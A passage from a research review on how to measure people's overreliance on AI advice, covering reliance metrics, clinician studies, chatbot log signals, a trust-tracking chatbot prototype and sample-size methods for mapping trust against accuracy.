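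Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure in an experiment that asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They analysed the answers of 199. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from an AI. About half the participants also saw the words that had most influenced the AI, highlighted in the text. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half.

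| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The highlighting made people more willing to adopt correct advice, though this result was borderline statistically significant. Its effect on self-reliance was far from significant, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

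People who saw only the advice switched to it 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished between the two. They mostly kept their first answers, which were little better than chance. Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates suggest otherwise. With highlighting, the rates were 38.9% and 30.6%, which is some sign that people could tell right advice from wrong.

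In other experiments, the two measures have moved in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. Either effect could be tiny, but explanations that persuade people whether the AI is right or wrong would produce this pattern.

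A combined score can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they did not measurably help participants catch errors. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that may be due to chance.

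Asking for a first answer also changes how people behave. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge earlier research suggesting that people who work through a problem alone are less likely to overrely on the advice that follows. They may also become attached to their own answer. Many people ask a chatbot a question because they have no answer yet, so these experiments may well underestimate how often they accept errors. Researchers can instead show people the advice immediately and use the answers of other people who worked without AI to estimate what they would have answered on their own, but this is also only an approximation.

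### Which people and tasks researchers have studied

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how researchers measure whether people rely on AI when they should. From 729 search results, they selected 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured this from behaviour, and sorted them into three views. In the *traditional* view (10 studies), people should follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, whatever they thought beforehand. The *appropriateness* view (10 studies) is that of Schemmer and colleagues. In the *dominance* view (2 studies), the question is whether the AI's influence on people's decisions is beneficial or harmful, and each of the eight combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers has a name.

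These views can classify the same decision differently. If a person and the AI are both wrong at first and the person keeps their answer, the decision is overreliance under the traditional view, excluded under the appropriateness view, and "detrimental reliance" under the dominance view. Correcting a mistake by following good advice is "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view, although most readers would not call it overreliance.

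Percentages are no easier to compare. Product A's error acceptance rate is 73%. Schemmer and colleagues define overreliance as giving up a correct answer for wrong advice, which makes the rate 12 of 20, or 60%. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same 12 cases by all 50 initial disagreements, which gives 24%. Readers who see overreliance of 24% in one study and 73% in another need to check the denominators before concluding anything about the users.

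The experiments also cover a narrow range of people and tasks. Twenty of the 22 used novices, mostly crowd workers, and 20 asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Seven used a simulated AI. The tasks included solving mazes, identifying birds and approving loans, and nearly half of the studies gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise. Most studies treated reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting advice on a question with a known correct answer. This is reasonable for a system that labels a loan application "approve" or "refuse", but much less so for one that writes a long report on the application.

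### What trust questionnaires leave out

Twenty of the 22 studies also asked participants for subjective ratings, such as how confident they were or how much they trusted the system. Raees and Papangelis argue that such ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. For example, a person may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust and reliance were more likely to follow the AI's recommendations, with a correlation of 0.425. The scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people did so.

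A more serious limitation is that even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly would not distinguish following correct advice from following wrong advice. In the hotel review experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to adopt its correct advice, but also more likely to give up their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. Both associations were small, but they suggest that a rise in trust scores after a redesign could mean users are catching fewer errors, accepting more corrections, or both.

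### Clinicians who ignored correct advice

The evidence on professionals looks different. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, applied a large set of measures to four medical studies with a reported total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. (Their figures for the separate studies add up to 314 clinicians.) In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final one. Three studies used simulated AI systems set to be right 70% or 80% of the time, and the fourth, on X-rays, used a trained model that was 78% accurate.

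| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Final diagnosis matched the AI's | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Clinician switched to the AI's diagnosis | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Self-anchoring ratio | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Automation bias ratio | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Appropriate reliance score | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The switching figures are shares of all cases, so they are lower than a switch fraction would be. They also show that agreement with the AI is a poor measure of its influence. In the MRI study, the radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's in 71% of cases, but they had switched to its view in only 3% of all cases. In the other matching cases, they already agreed with it.

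Both ratios compare the odds of a harmful response to advice with the odds of a helpful one. The self-anchoring ratio applies when the advice is correct, and is above 1 if clinicians keep a wrong diagnosis more often than they correct it. The MRI radiologists overwhelmingly kept their wrong diagnoses, and the endoscopy group kept theirs about twice as often as they accepted the correction. The X-ray group usually accepted the correction, but this is weak evidence because the group was only seven orthopaedists looking at 12 images each. The automation bias ratio applies when the advice is wrong. It is well below 1 in all four studies, so clinicians kept a correct diagnosis much more often than they abandoned it for the AI's wrong advice.

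So most of these clinicians were more at risk of ignoring good advice than of accepting bad advice. This may be partly because they had to commit to a diagnosis first. Reliance also varied with experience. When the AI in the ECG study gave advice without an explanation, novices switched to its diagnosis in 25% of cases and experts in 6%. The automation bias ratio was 0.62 for novices and 0.13 for experts.

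Campagner and colleagues' score counts a case in which clinician and AI were both right from the start as appropriate reliance only if the clinician's confidence rose after seeing the advice. A radiologist who was already certain of a correct diagnosis could not become more confident, so the score treats the case like a failure to use the AI properly. Given the agreement and error figures, radiologist and AI were both right from the start in at least 60% of the MRI cases. The scores therefore don't show that the MRI radiologists relied on the AI badly in 72% of cases. The ratios are better evidence that the radiologists neglected correct advice.

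### Why conversations don't fit the design

All these measures assume that a person has an answer, receives advice and then makes a decision. Ibrahim and colleagues give three reasons why this assumption works poorly for conversational models.

Overreliance can be harder to measure when people use a model interactively. A user asks a question, objects to part of the reply, adds details and asks again, so there may be no moment at which they accept or reject the advice. The model can also influence how they frame the problem before it recommends anything. After twenty exchanges about whether to move to another city, it would be hard to tell which of the user's reasons were originally their own.

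Agreement and switch fraction also cannot record when a user adopts only part of a complex text. A user may accept a model's argument but not its conclusion, or keep the structure of a draft but replace half of the facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the output the user adopts, for example in words or suggestions, and whether they click on sources or ask follow-up questions. Companies can look for similar signals in product logs. However, the amount of text adopted is a poor guide to the harm. A lawyer who rewrites a whole summary but keeps one invented witness has adopted little of the text, but that error could still damage the case.

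The last reason is that the models are general-purpose. Many of their uses, such as career advice and emotional support, have no agreed right answer, so researchers can't sort the advice into right and wrong before measuring who followed it.

The older measures still work for checkable claims within a conversation, such as a drug dose or a court citation. Researchers can plant errors in such claims and calculate an error acceptance rate without asking participants for their own answers before they see the AI's.

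### Judging reliance by its results

When nobody can check whether an output is correct, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by whether users achieve what they wanted. Reliance is appropriate if users rely on the model and succeed, and it is overreliance if they rely on it and fail. Underreliance is when users fail without the model but could have succeeded only by relying on it.

Measuring outcomes can reveal harm that follows a correct answer. In Benk and Sokol's example, a hiker got a correct answer about which path was shorter, took that path, and was injured in a storm. An error acceptance rate would not count this case as a problem because the answer was correct.

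Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading reliance by whether the AI's advice turned out to be correct, because a single outcome partly depends on luck. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happens to fail. They also imagine two identical loan applications for which the AI gives the same recommendation. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, this measure counts following the advice as appropriate in one case and not in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart beforehand.

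Their objection applies at least as strongly to outcomes for the user, because even more can happen between the advice and the result. A jobseeker who takes good advice on an application would count as overreliant if the employer hired someone else, even if no application could have got them the job. This is because the proposed definition of overreliance, unlike that of underreliance, doesn't depend on whether another course would have worked. Conversely, someone who put all their savings into one company's shares because a chatbot suggested it would count as having relied on it appropriately if the price doubled.

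Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by the person's strategy rather than the result of each decision. Reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's recommendation when the AI can be expected to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time on a task and the AI 99.999% of the time. Over 100,000 such decisions, the person would make about 40,000 mistakes alone and about one by always following the AI. If reliance is graded by results, that one mistake counts as inappropriate reliance, even though always following the AI is clearly the better policy.

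The objection is much weaker when researchers average over many people. If they randomly give half of a large group access to a chatbot, good and bad luck should be about equally common in both halves. Comparing how the two halves fare shows whether access helped overall, but not which users relied too much. There could be no overall difference because the chatbot had no effect, or because it helped some people as much as it harmed others.

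To judge whether a person's strategy for relying on an AI is sound, someone must know how accurate both the AI and the person are likely to be. Past performance on the whole task helps, but accuracy can vary with the situation. Fok and Weld point out that a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there and leave it on elsewhere. To judge whether a chatbot's users are relying on it sensibly, researchers would need to know how accurate the chatbot is on each kind of question, and how accurate those users would be without it.

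## Can overreliance be detected in a product people are already using?

In a laboratory, researchers know which AI answers are wrong because they chose or planted the errors. A company that runs a chatbot has far more data on what people do with answers, but it usually doesn't know which answers were wrong. It can count how often users accept answers, but to detect overreliance it must also check some of those answers for errors.

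### What a product's logs contain

A product can record whether users copy, edit or challenge an answer, whether they click on its sources, and how long they take to accept it, but each of these signals has more than one explanation.

| Signal | Usual reading | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an answer | The user accepted it | The user pasted it into a search engine to check it |
| Editing an answer | The user reviewed it | The user changed the tone and left a false claim in place |
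| Challenging an answer | The user doubted it | The user doubted it, asked again and then gave in |
| Clicking on a source | The user checked it | The user opened the page but didn't read it |
| Accepting within seconds | The user didn't think about it | The user already knew the answer was right |

The logs also cover only what users do inside the product. If a lawyer copies a citation from a chatbot, looks it up in a legal database and then discards it, the chatbot's logs record only the copying.

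Follow-up messages look more promising because users sometimes write that an answer is wrong, though most of the time they don't comment on it. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. About 82% were neutral and 17% negative. Most of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, and a user who moves on this way may have been satisfied or may have believed something false. A complaint isn't proof of an error either, since some users objected when a model correctly refused a sensitive request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) lists badly written prompts as another possible cause of complaints.

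Users may even give higher ratings to conversations in which they rely too much on the AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude could distort users' beliefs, or users left moral judgements or personal decisions to it. In the feedback data they examined, users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that treated a thumbs-up as a sign of a reliable answer would miss some of its worst cases.

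### How often users visibly question answers

The most direct company figures on whether users check AI answers come from Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. A Claude model labelled each conversation for the presence or absence of 11 user behaviours, three of which concern evaluating answers. The index gives separate figures for conversations that produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or code.

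| Behaviour | All conversations | With an artifact | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks important facts and claims | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questions reasoning that doesn't hold up | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Identifies missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |

Users who asked for artifacts gave more detailed instructions but questioned the results less. Anthropic suggests that they may question polished output less because it looks finished, or because they test it elsewhere, for example by running the code. Factual precision may also matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface.

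The 8.7% figure does not mean that only 8.7% of users check facts. A conversation about a birthday poem may contain no fact worth checking, and users can compare a claim with what they already know without typing anything. The researchers could observe only 11 of the 24 behaviours in their framework, because the rest happen outside the chat. They also warn that their sample probably contains many early adopters.

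The sample includes only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out anyone who asks one question, believes the answer and leaves. This is a more serious problem for detecting overreliance. The selection also complicates one of the main findings, that users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations where they refined their request and in only 3.2% of the others. Questioning an answer is itself a way of staying in the conversation, as Anthropic advises people to do, and a longer conversation gives users more chances to question something.

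Sharma and colleagues' sample is much larger, at 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.048% of them, their classifier found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. The researchers consider this a lower bound. Privacy rules limited them to single transcripts, and a person who acts on a false answer may never return to report what happened. The classifier is also fairly coarse. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating of "mild" would meet this standard unless the human chose "severe".

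### Grading a sample of answers

Neither analysis compares how often users accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones. To measure this, a company can draw a random sample of answers to one kind of question and have people grade them without seeing what the user did next. It can then calculate the share of right answers that users accepted and the share of wrong answers they accepted, which is the error acceptance rate.

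Suppose two products each have 400 graded answers, of which 340 are right and 60 are wrong (the figures are invented).

| | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
| All answers accepted | 284 of 400 (71%) | 284 of 400 (71%) |
| Right answers accepted | 245 of 340 (72%) | 278 of 340 (82%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 39 of 60 (65%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |

The products look identical without the grades, which show that Y's users reject most errors while X's users hardly distinguish errors from correct answers.

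As a product improves, the company has to grade more answers to measure the error acceptance rate with the same precision. With 60 wrong answers, X's rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If the product were right 95% of the time, 400 graded answers would include only about 20 wrong ones, and the margin would grow to about 21 points. The company could grade more of the answers that are likely to be wrong, such as those on which two models disagree, but it would then have to weight the results so that these answers didn't count for more than their share of real use.

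Graders also need to judge each answer by the facts at the time it was given. If they used today's facts, they would count some correct answers in old conversations as errors. For example, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked people which country has the most forest per person. The right answer was Suriname during the experiment, but Guyana overtook it soon afterwards.

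Privacy is another obstacle, because graders have to read what users wrote. A company can use a language model as the grader instead, as long as it compares some of the model's grades with those of human experts. The comparison is needed because a model may mark as correct the mistakes it would make itself.

Even if the sample is graded well, the error acceptance rate in the logs may be higher than the rate at which people acted on errors, because some users who copied a wrong answer will have checked it elsewhere and discarded it. To check, the company could ask a random sample of users what they did with an answer, or pay volunteers to let it record their browsing.

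### The behaviour of people who accept errors

If certain behaviours reliably accompanied overreliance, a product could monitor them without grading every answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for such behaviours in 77 people recruited from two universities, with an average age of 22. Participants used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 while a browser extension recorded their scrolling, clicking, typing, copying and pausing.

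There were three tasks, each with a limit of 15 minutes, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to make errors in all of them:

- In a quiz, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot gave a bad ranking and defended it, for example by recommending matches on the moon, where there is no air. The researchers measured overreliance by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.
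- Participants also summarised a 700-word article on sneezing. The chatbot's version contained 11 small errors, such as "cells" where the article had "particulates".
- For a trip to Copenhagen, the chatbot supplied 20 false details, including wrong admission prices. In this task and the summary, overreliance was the share of the planted errors that remained in the participant's work.

Five patterns separated people with high overreliance scores from those with low ones.

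| Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Copied and pasted 5 or 6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Copied and pasted 1 to 3 times a minute, sometimes editing afterwards |
| Summary and trip | No matching pattern | Read the task page before doing anything else |
| Quiz | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked the items alone |
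| Summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Made small edits at precise places |
| Quiz | Paused, then typed a question to the chatbot | No matching pattern |

The last pattern shows that challenging a chatbot is not always a sign of healthy doubt. People in this group asked sensible questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and then accepted the chatbot's reply. One participant wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me". Anthropic's index would probably count such a question as good evaluation. However, the researchers had told the chatbot to stand by its errors. If a model corrected itself when challenged, the same questions might be a useful check.

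The link between copying and overreliance is partly built into the measure, because someone who pastes more of a text with planted errors will usually end up with more errors. The study didn't include a chatbot that gave correct answers for comparison, so it can't show whether heavy copiers would have copied less from a bad answer than from a good one.

It is also unclear how well these patterns would predict overreliance in new users. Liu and colleagues cut the logs into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar segments, which produced 154 clusters. They kept the 54 whose average overreliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by no more than 0.15 between the data used to form the clusters and data they had held back. Of these 54, 18 had significantly high or low scores, and the five patterns come mainly from those 18.

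Liu and colleagues did not build a detector, saying they had too little data, so it is unknown how many overreliant users one would catch or how many careful users it would wrongly flag. Each segment has the participant's score for the whole task, so a cluster can show what overreliant people tend to do, but not that someone is accepting an error at that moment. They add that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour.

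### Checks that a product cannot see

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Participants mostly checked the chatbot's answers, or didn't, out of habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited a page other than an AI tool for every question, 63 did so for none, and only 54 did so for some. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they looked elsewhere.

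Very little of this would have appeared in the chatbot's own logs. About 60% of participants never sent it a message, and pages linked in its answers made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that people visited. A product that measured checking by clicks on its sources would have missed nearly all of it.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check outside sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. They were also more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. However, the researchers measured trust at the end of the experiment, so some people may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot in an error. People who felt familiar with a topic agreed more with wrong answers.

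Knowledge of chatbots did seem to help. Participants rated how well they understood terms such as "token" and "hallucination", and those who rated themselves higher were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. They were not significantly more likely to check, so they may have been better at judging what they found.

Visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict better answers, but this is weak evidence that web searches are useless, because the researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict and taken the wrong options from misleading search results. People who used other AI tools were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using such tools to verify answers. But the same people were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual, so people who consult several AI tools may be more accurate for other reasons.

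The experiment also tested whether a warm tone makes people more trusting. Half of the participants saw answers that opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis and emotional language. Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but it roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03).

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was almost as large and only just missed significance (p = 0.057), and the effect for all answers together was smaller and not significant (p = 0.077). Users may tend to agree with a friendly chatbot in general, or they may be especially likely to accept its errors, and the results fit both explanations about equally well. It is also possible that there is no effect.

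Participants probably did more checking than they would in ordinary use, because they had a "Web Search" button beside each question and knew that the extension was recording them. Most people who began the survey dropped out after the introduction, which the researchers attribute to the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

### CRiDiT, an attempt to track the gap live

A more ambitious approach is to estimate a user's trust and the system's trustworthiness during the conversation and step in when they diverge. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that does this and tried it on hiring, financial and legal tasks. The name stands for "Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust". It works as follows:

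1. A questionnaire gives a starting value for the user's trust, H, between 0 and 1. The system's trustworthiness, M, starts at 0.925, the underlying model's score on the exam benchmark MMLU.
2. Before each reply, a hidden researcher can plant a flaw or request a correction, and enters how good or bad the event is. The software combines this with earlier evidence to update M.
3. The user reads the reply, accepts or rejects it, and rates it. The software updates H, giving the decision to accept or reject about 85% of the weight.
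4. The software calculates the gap, H − M, and compares it with a threshold of 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.
5. If the gap is above the threshold, the user sees a warning to verify the output. If it is equally far below zero, a message says that the system generally performs well. The researcher can also have the model explain or correct its answer.

M is calculated from three amounts that add up to 1: belief that the system is trustworthy, belief that it is untrustworthy, and an undecided remainder. M is the first amount plus half the remainder, so it starts at 0.85 + 0.15/2 = 0.925.

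One legal session developed like this:

| Step | Event | H | M | H − M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting values | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | First flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| 4 | User's trust rises | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | Second flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | User's trust falls | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |

The peak at step 5 is misleading because the software lowers M before the user has seen the flawed reply. The user therefore appears to trust the system too much for one step, however quickly they notice the problem.

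Ding and colleagues ran 15 sessions with one participant each and logged 144 steps. They wanted to find faults in the design, and they found several. The study therefore tests the design rather than a population of users.

The most basic problem was the starting value of M, a score on general exam questions, which is poor evidence of how well a model analyses a particular legal dispute. Participants began with an average H of 0.658, and none was above 0.746, so the software classified all 15 as undertrusting before they had asked anything. The starting H was also an attitude score, not an estimate of accuracy, and some questionnaire answers counted the wrong way, so greater concern about privacy raised it.

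The thresholds did not work as intended either. The gap was large enough to trigger a response in 103 of the 144 steps, or 72%. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold because the researchers considered them the riskiest, but they triggered responses least often (64%, against 82% for financial tasks) because their gaps were smaller.

The responses had mixed results. When the warning appeared alone, H stayed the same in 21 of 26 overtrust steps. The design called for explanations when users trusted the system too much, but additional explanations narrowed the gap in only 1 of 4 such cases. Corrections narrowed it in all 6, because the researcher recorded each correction as evidence in the system's favour, which raised M. This narrowing doesn't show that users became more cautious, since H rose in 3 of the 6 cases.

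A researcher supplied the evidence for M, so the study can't show whether the software would detect overtrust on its own. Ding and colleagues propose automating that step. They also propose either basing the starting value on performance in the same kind of task or making no judgement until there is enough evidence. In a live product, a graded sample of answers could supply that starting value, provided users also reported what share of those answers they expected to be right.

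## How is a map of trust against accuracy drawn?

To find out where users trust a product too much, a company has to measure perceived accuracy and accuracy separately for each kind of question. The results form a map made of cells. Each cell is a combination of task, subject and user group, such as tax questions from new users. The company works through six steps:

1. Define the cells.
2. Draw a sample of real questions for each cell.
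3. Grade the product's answers.
4. Ask users how likely those same answers are to be correct.
5. Plot each cell with its margin of error.
6. Size each cell's mark by how often people ask that kind of question.

Suppose a company does this for four kinds of question and gets these (invented) results.

| Cell | Perceived accuracy | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel ideas | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
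| Medicine interactions | 0.93 | 0.90 | +0.03 |
| Tax allowances | 0.88 | 0.70 | +0.18 |
| Document summaries | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 |

Users slightly underrate the travel ideas and slightly overrate the answers about medicines. The gap between trust and accuracy is largest for the answers about tax allowances, even though users trust those answers least.

### Defining the cells

A map cell defined by subject alone is too broad, because a chatbot's accuracy may differ a lot between tasks on the same subject, such as looking up a tax rule, writing a letter to the tax office and summarising a tax return. The classification scheme in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) labels the task separately from the subject. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) sorts conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into 24 topics defined by OpenAI and also labels each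 conversation as work, coursework or personal.

Combining those 24 topics and three purposes with two user groups, new and experienced, would give 144 cells. Each cell needs roughly 160 graded answers (the calculation is below), so the whole map would need about 23,000. Grading them at five minutes each would take more than 1,900 hours. Most companies would do better to start with ten or twenty cells and separate two kinds of question only where accuracy or trust is likely to differ between them.

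It is hard to guess where accuracy differs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, analysed the results of 22 models on a set of difficult science questions. It found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. A small pilot is a better guide than intuition. The company can grade 20 or 30 answers on each subject, use the results to choose the map's cells, and then measure the gaps on fresh answers.

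### Drawing questions from real use

A company can sample its own logs. Outsiders can use public collections such as *ShareChat* (2025), which has conversations from five chatbots. Its coverage is uneven, with one analysis including 101,989 ChatGPT conversations but only 946 with Claude.

Benchmarks are easier to obtain but a poor substitute. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% chose any of their questions by random sampling.

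Test questions written for one particular product can still differ greatly from the questions its users ask. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a chatbot for students at a Warsaw university faculty. They used a Google AI tool to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and collected 322 real questions by asking students what they had recently needed to know. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the real ones averaged 6.8, with "Session end date?" a typical example.

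The chatbot searches for relevant pages before it answers. Depending on the search method, the right page was among the first five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, but only 53% to 55% of the real ones. The method that did best on the generated questions dropped the most, and on the real ones it was no better than simpler, faster methods. These figures measure search, not the accuracy of the final answers, but a chatbot that hasn't found the right page will often answer badly.

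Even the 55% is close to what a system would have scored by ignoring the question. Students asked about the same few pages so often that always returning the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5%.

Nearly half of the real questions (49%) had no single page that could answer them. They required live data or personal details, or were too ambiguous. The search scores leave these questions out. A map that did the same would describe only the questions that are easy to grade, so it should also report the share of ungradable questions in each cell. (The students wrote their questions in a survey and might have typed something longer into a chatbot, so questions from logs would be better still.)

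### Grading the answers and asking the users

People can grade these answers the same way they grade answers sampled from logs. If a company uses a language model to grade them instead, the model's mistakes can change the measured gap between trust and accuracy.

Suppose the model passes 95% of the right answers about tax allowances but also passes 40% of the wrong ones. It will report an accuracy of 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.785 instead of 0.70. The gap will appear to be about 0.10 instead of 0.18, so a lenient grader makes users look less overtrusting than they are. The human grades that the company needs anyway to check the model can also correct for this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses them to estimate how often the model passes right answers and rejects wrong ones. The standard correction is then

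$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{share passed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

where sensitivity is the share of right answers that the model passes and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Here this gives (0.785 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.70. The margin of error should also allow for the limited number of answers that humans graded.

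The company then asks people from the cell's user group how likely the same answers are to be correct, as in the Irvine experiments. This lets the company measure the gap between trust and accuracy on a single set of questions. Asking users once how many tax answers in 100 they expect to be right would take less work, but they might imagine simple questions about tax rates while the graders were marking complicated ones about inheritance.

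### Scatter plot, heat map or calibration curves

When there are only a few cells, a scatter plot can show them in the most detail. It is laid out like Lee and See's diagram, with overtrust above the diagonal. Tax allowances sit 18 points above the diagonal and travel ideas 5 points below it. Unlike a column of gaps, the plot also makes it obvious that the four points lie almost in a flat row, because perceived accuracy ranges only from 0.88 to 0.93 while actual accuracy ranges from 0.70 to 0.95.

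The area of each dot can show how often people ask that kind of question. Suppose that of every 1,000 questions, 500 are about travel, 350 ask for summaries, 100 are about medicines and 50 are about tax allowances. The product gives 70 wrong summaries and 15 wrong answers about tax, even though the gap between trust and accuracy is almost twice as large for tax. Volume doesn't measure harm, since one wrong answer about medicines could matter more than all the bad travel ideas combined.

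With dozens of cells, the dots overlap and a heat map is easier to read. It could have a row for each task and a column for each user group, with one colour for overtrust, another for undertrust and white for no gap. But a heat map of gaps doesn't show the levels of trust and accuracy, so a cell where users expect 90% and get 80% has the same colour as one where they expect 50% and get 40%. It also makes a gap based on 15 answers look as reliable as one based on 1,500, so the company should leave cells with too little data blank. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) similarly omits topics with fewer than 100 conversations when it plots conversation length by topic.

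Neither plot shows whether people can tell good answers from bad ones within a cell. A calibration curve or an AUC for each cell would show this. But a curve with five bins of 100 answers each needs 500 graded answers, so it is practical only for a few important cells.

### How many answers a cell needs

Even if the company draws its sample well, a cell's measured accuracy will differ from its true accuracy by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the 95% margin of error:

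$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ is the number of graded answers. For document summaries, $p$ is 0.80, so the margin shrinks to 0.10 when $n$ reaches 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.10², or 62 answers.

But 62 answers are too few to detect the gap reliably. If the true gap is 0.10, the measured gap will be below 0.10 about half the time, and the company will then be unable to rule out a gap of zero. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the company replaces 1.96 with 2.80 in the calculation, which raises the number of answers to 126. Because the ratings also vary, it needs still more. If they have a standard deviation of 20 points, and users rate wrong answers as highly as right ones, the company needs 157 answers, each rated by a different person.

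| Accuracy | Margin of 0.10 | 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.10 | The same, allowing for variation in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 answers | 71 | 103 |
| 80% | 62 answers | 126 | 157 |
| 70% | 81 answers | 165 | 197 |

Showing that a gap is real takes roughly four times as many answers when the gap is half as large. The gap of 0.03 for medicines would take more than 1,100 answers.

By this standard, Steyvers and colleagues had too few questions to map trust by subject. They used 35 per subject, which was reasonable for the pooled results they reported. But if GPT-3.5 answered 55% of the questions in a subject correctly, the margin of error on its accuracy was about 16 points, not counting any error from the ratings.

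The formula is unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations with 100 questions that intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%. If each cell has 100 graded answers and perceived accuracy is treated as exact, Wilson intervals give the following ranges for the example.

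| Cell | Gap | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Travel ideas | −0.05 | −0.08 to +0.01 |
| Medicine interactions | +0.03 | −0.01 to +0.10 |
| Tax allowances | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.28 |
| Document summaries | +0.10 | +0.03 to +0.19 |

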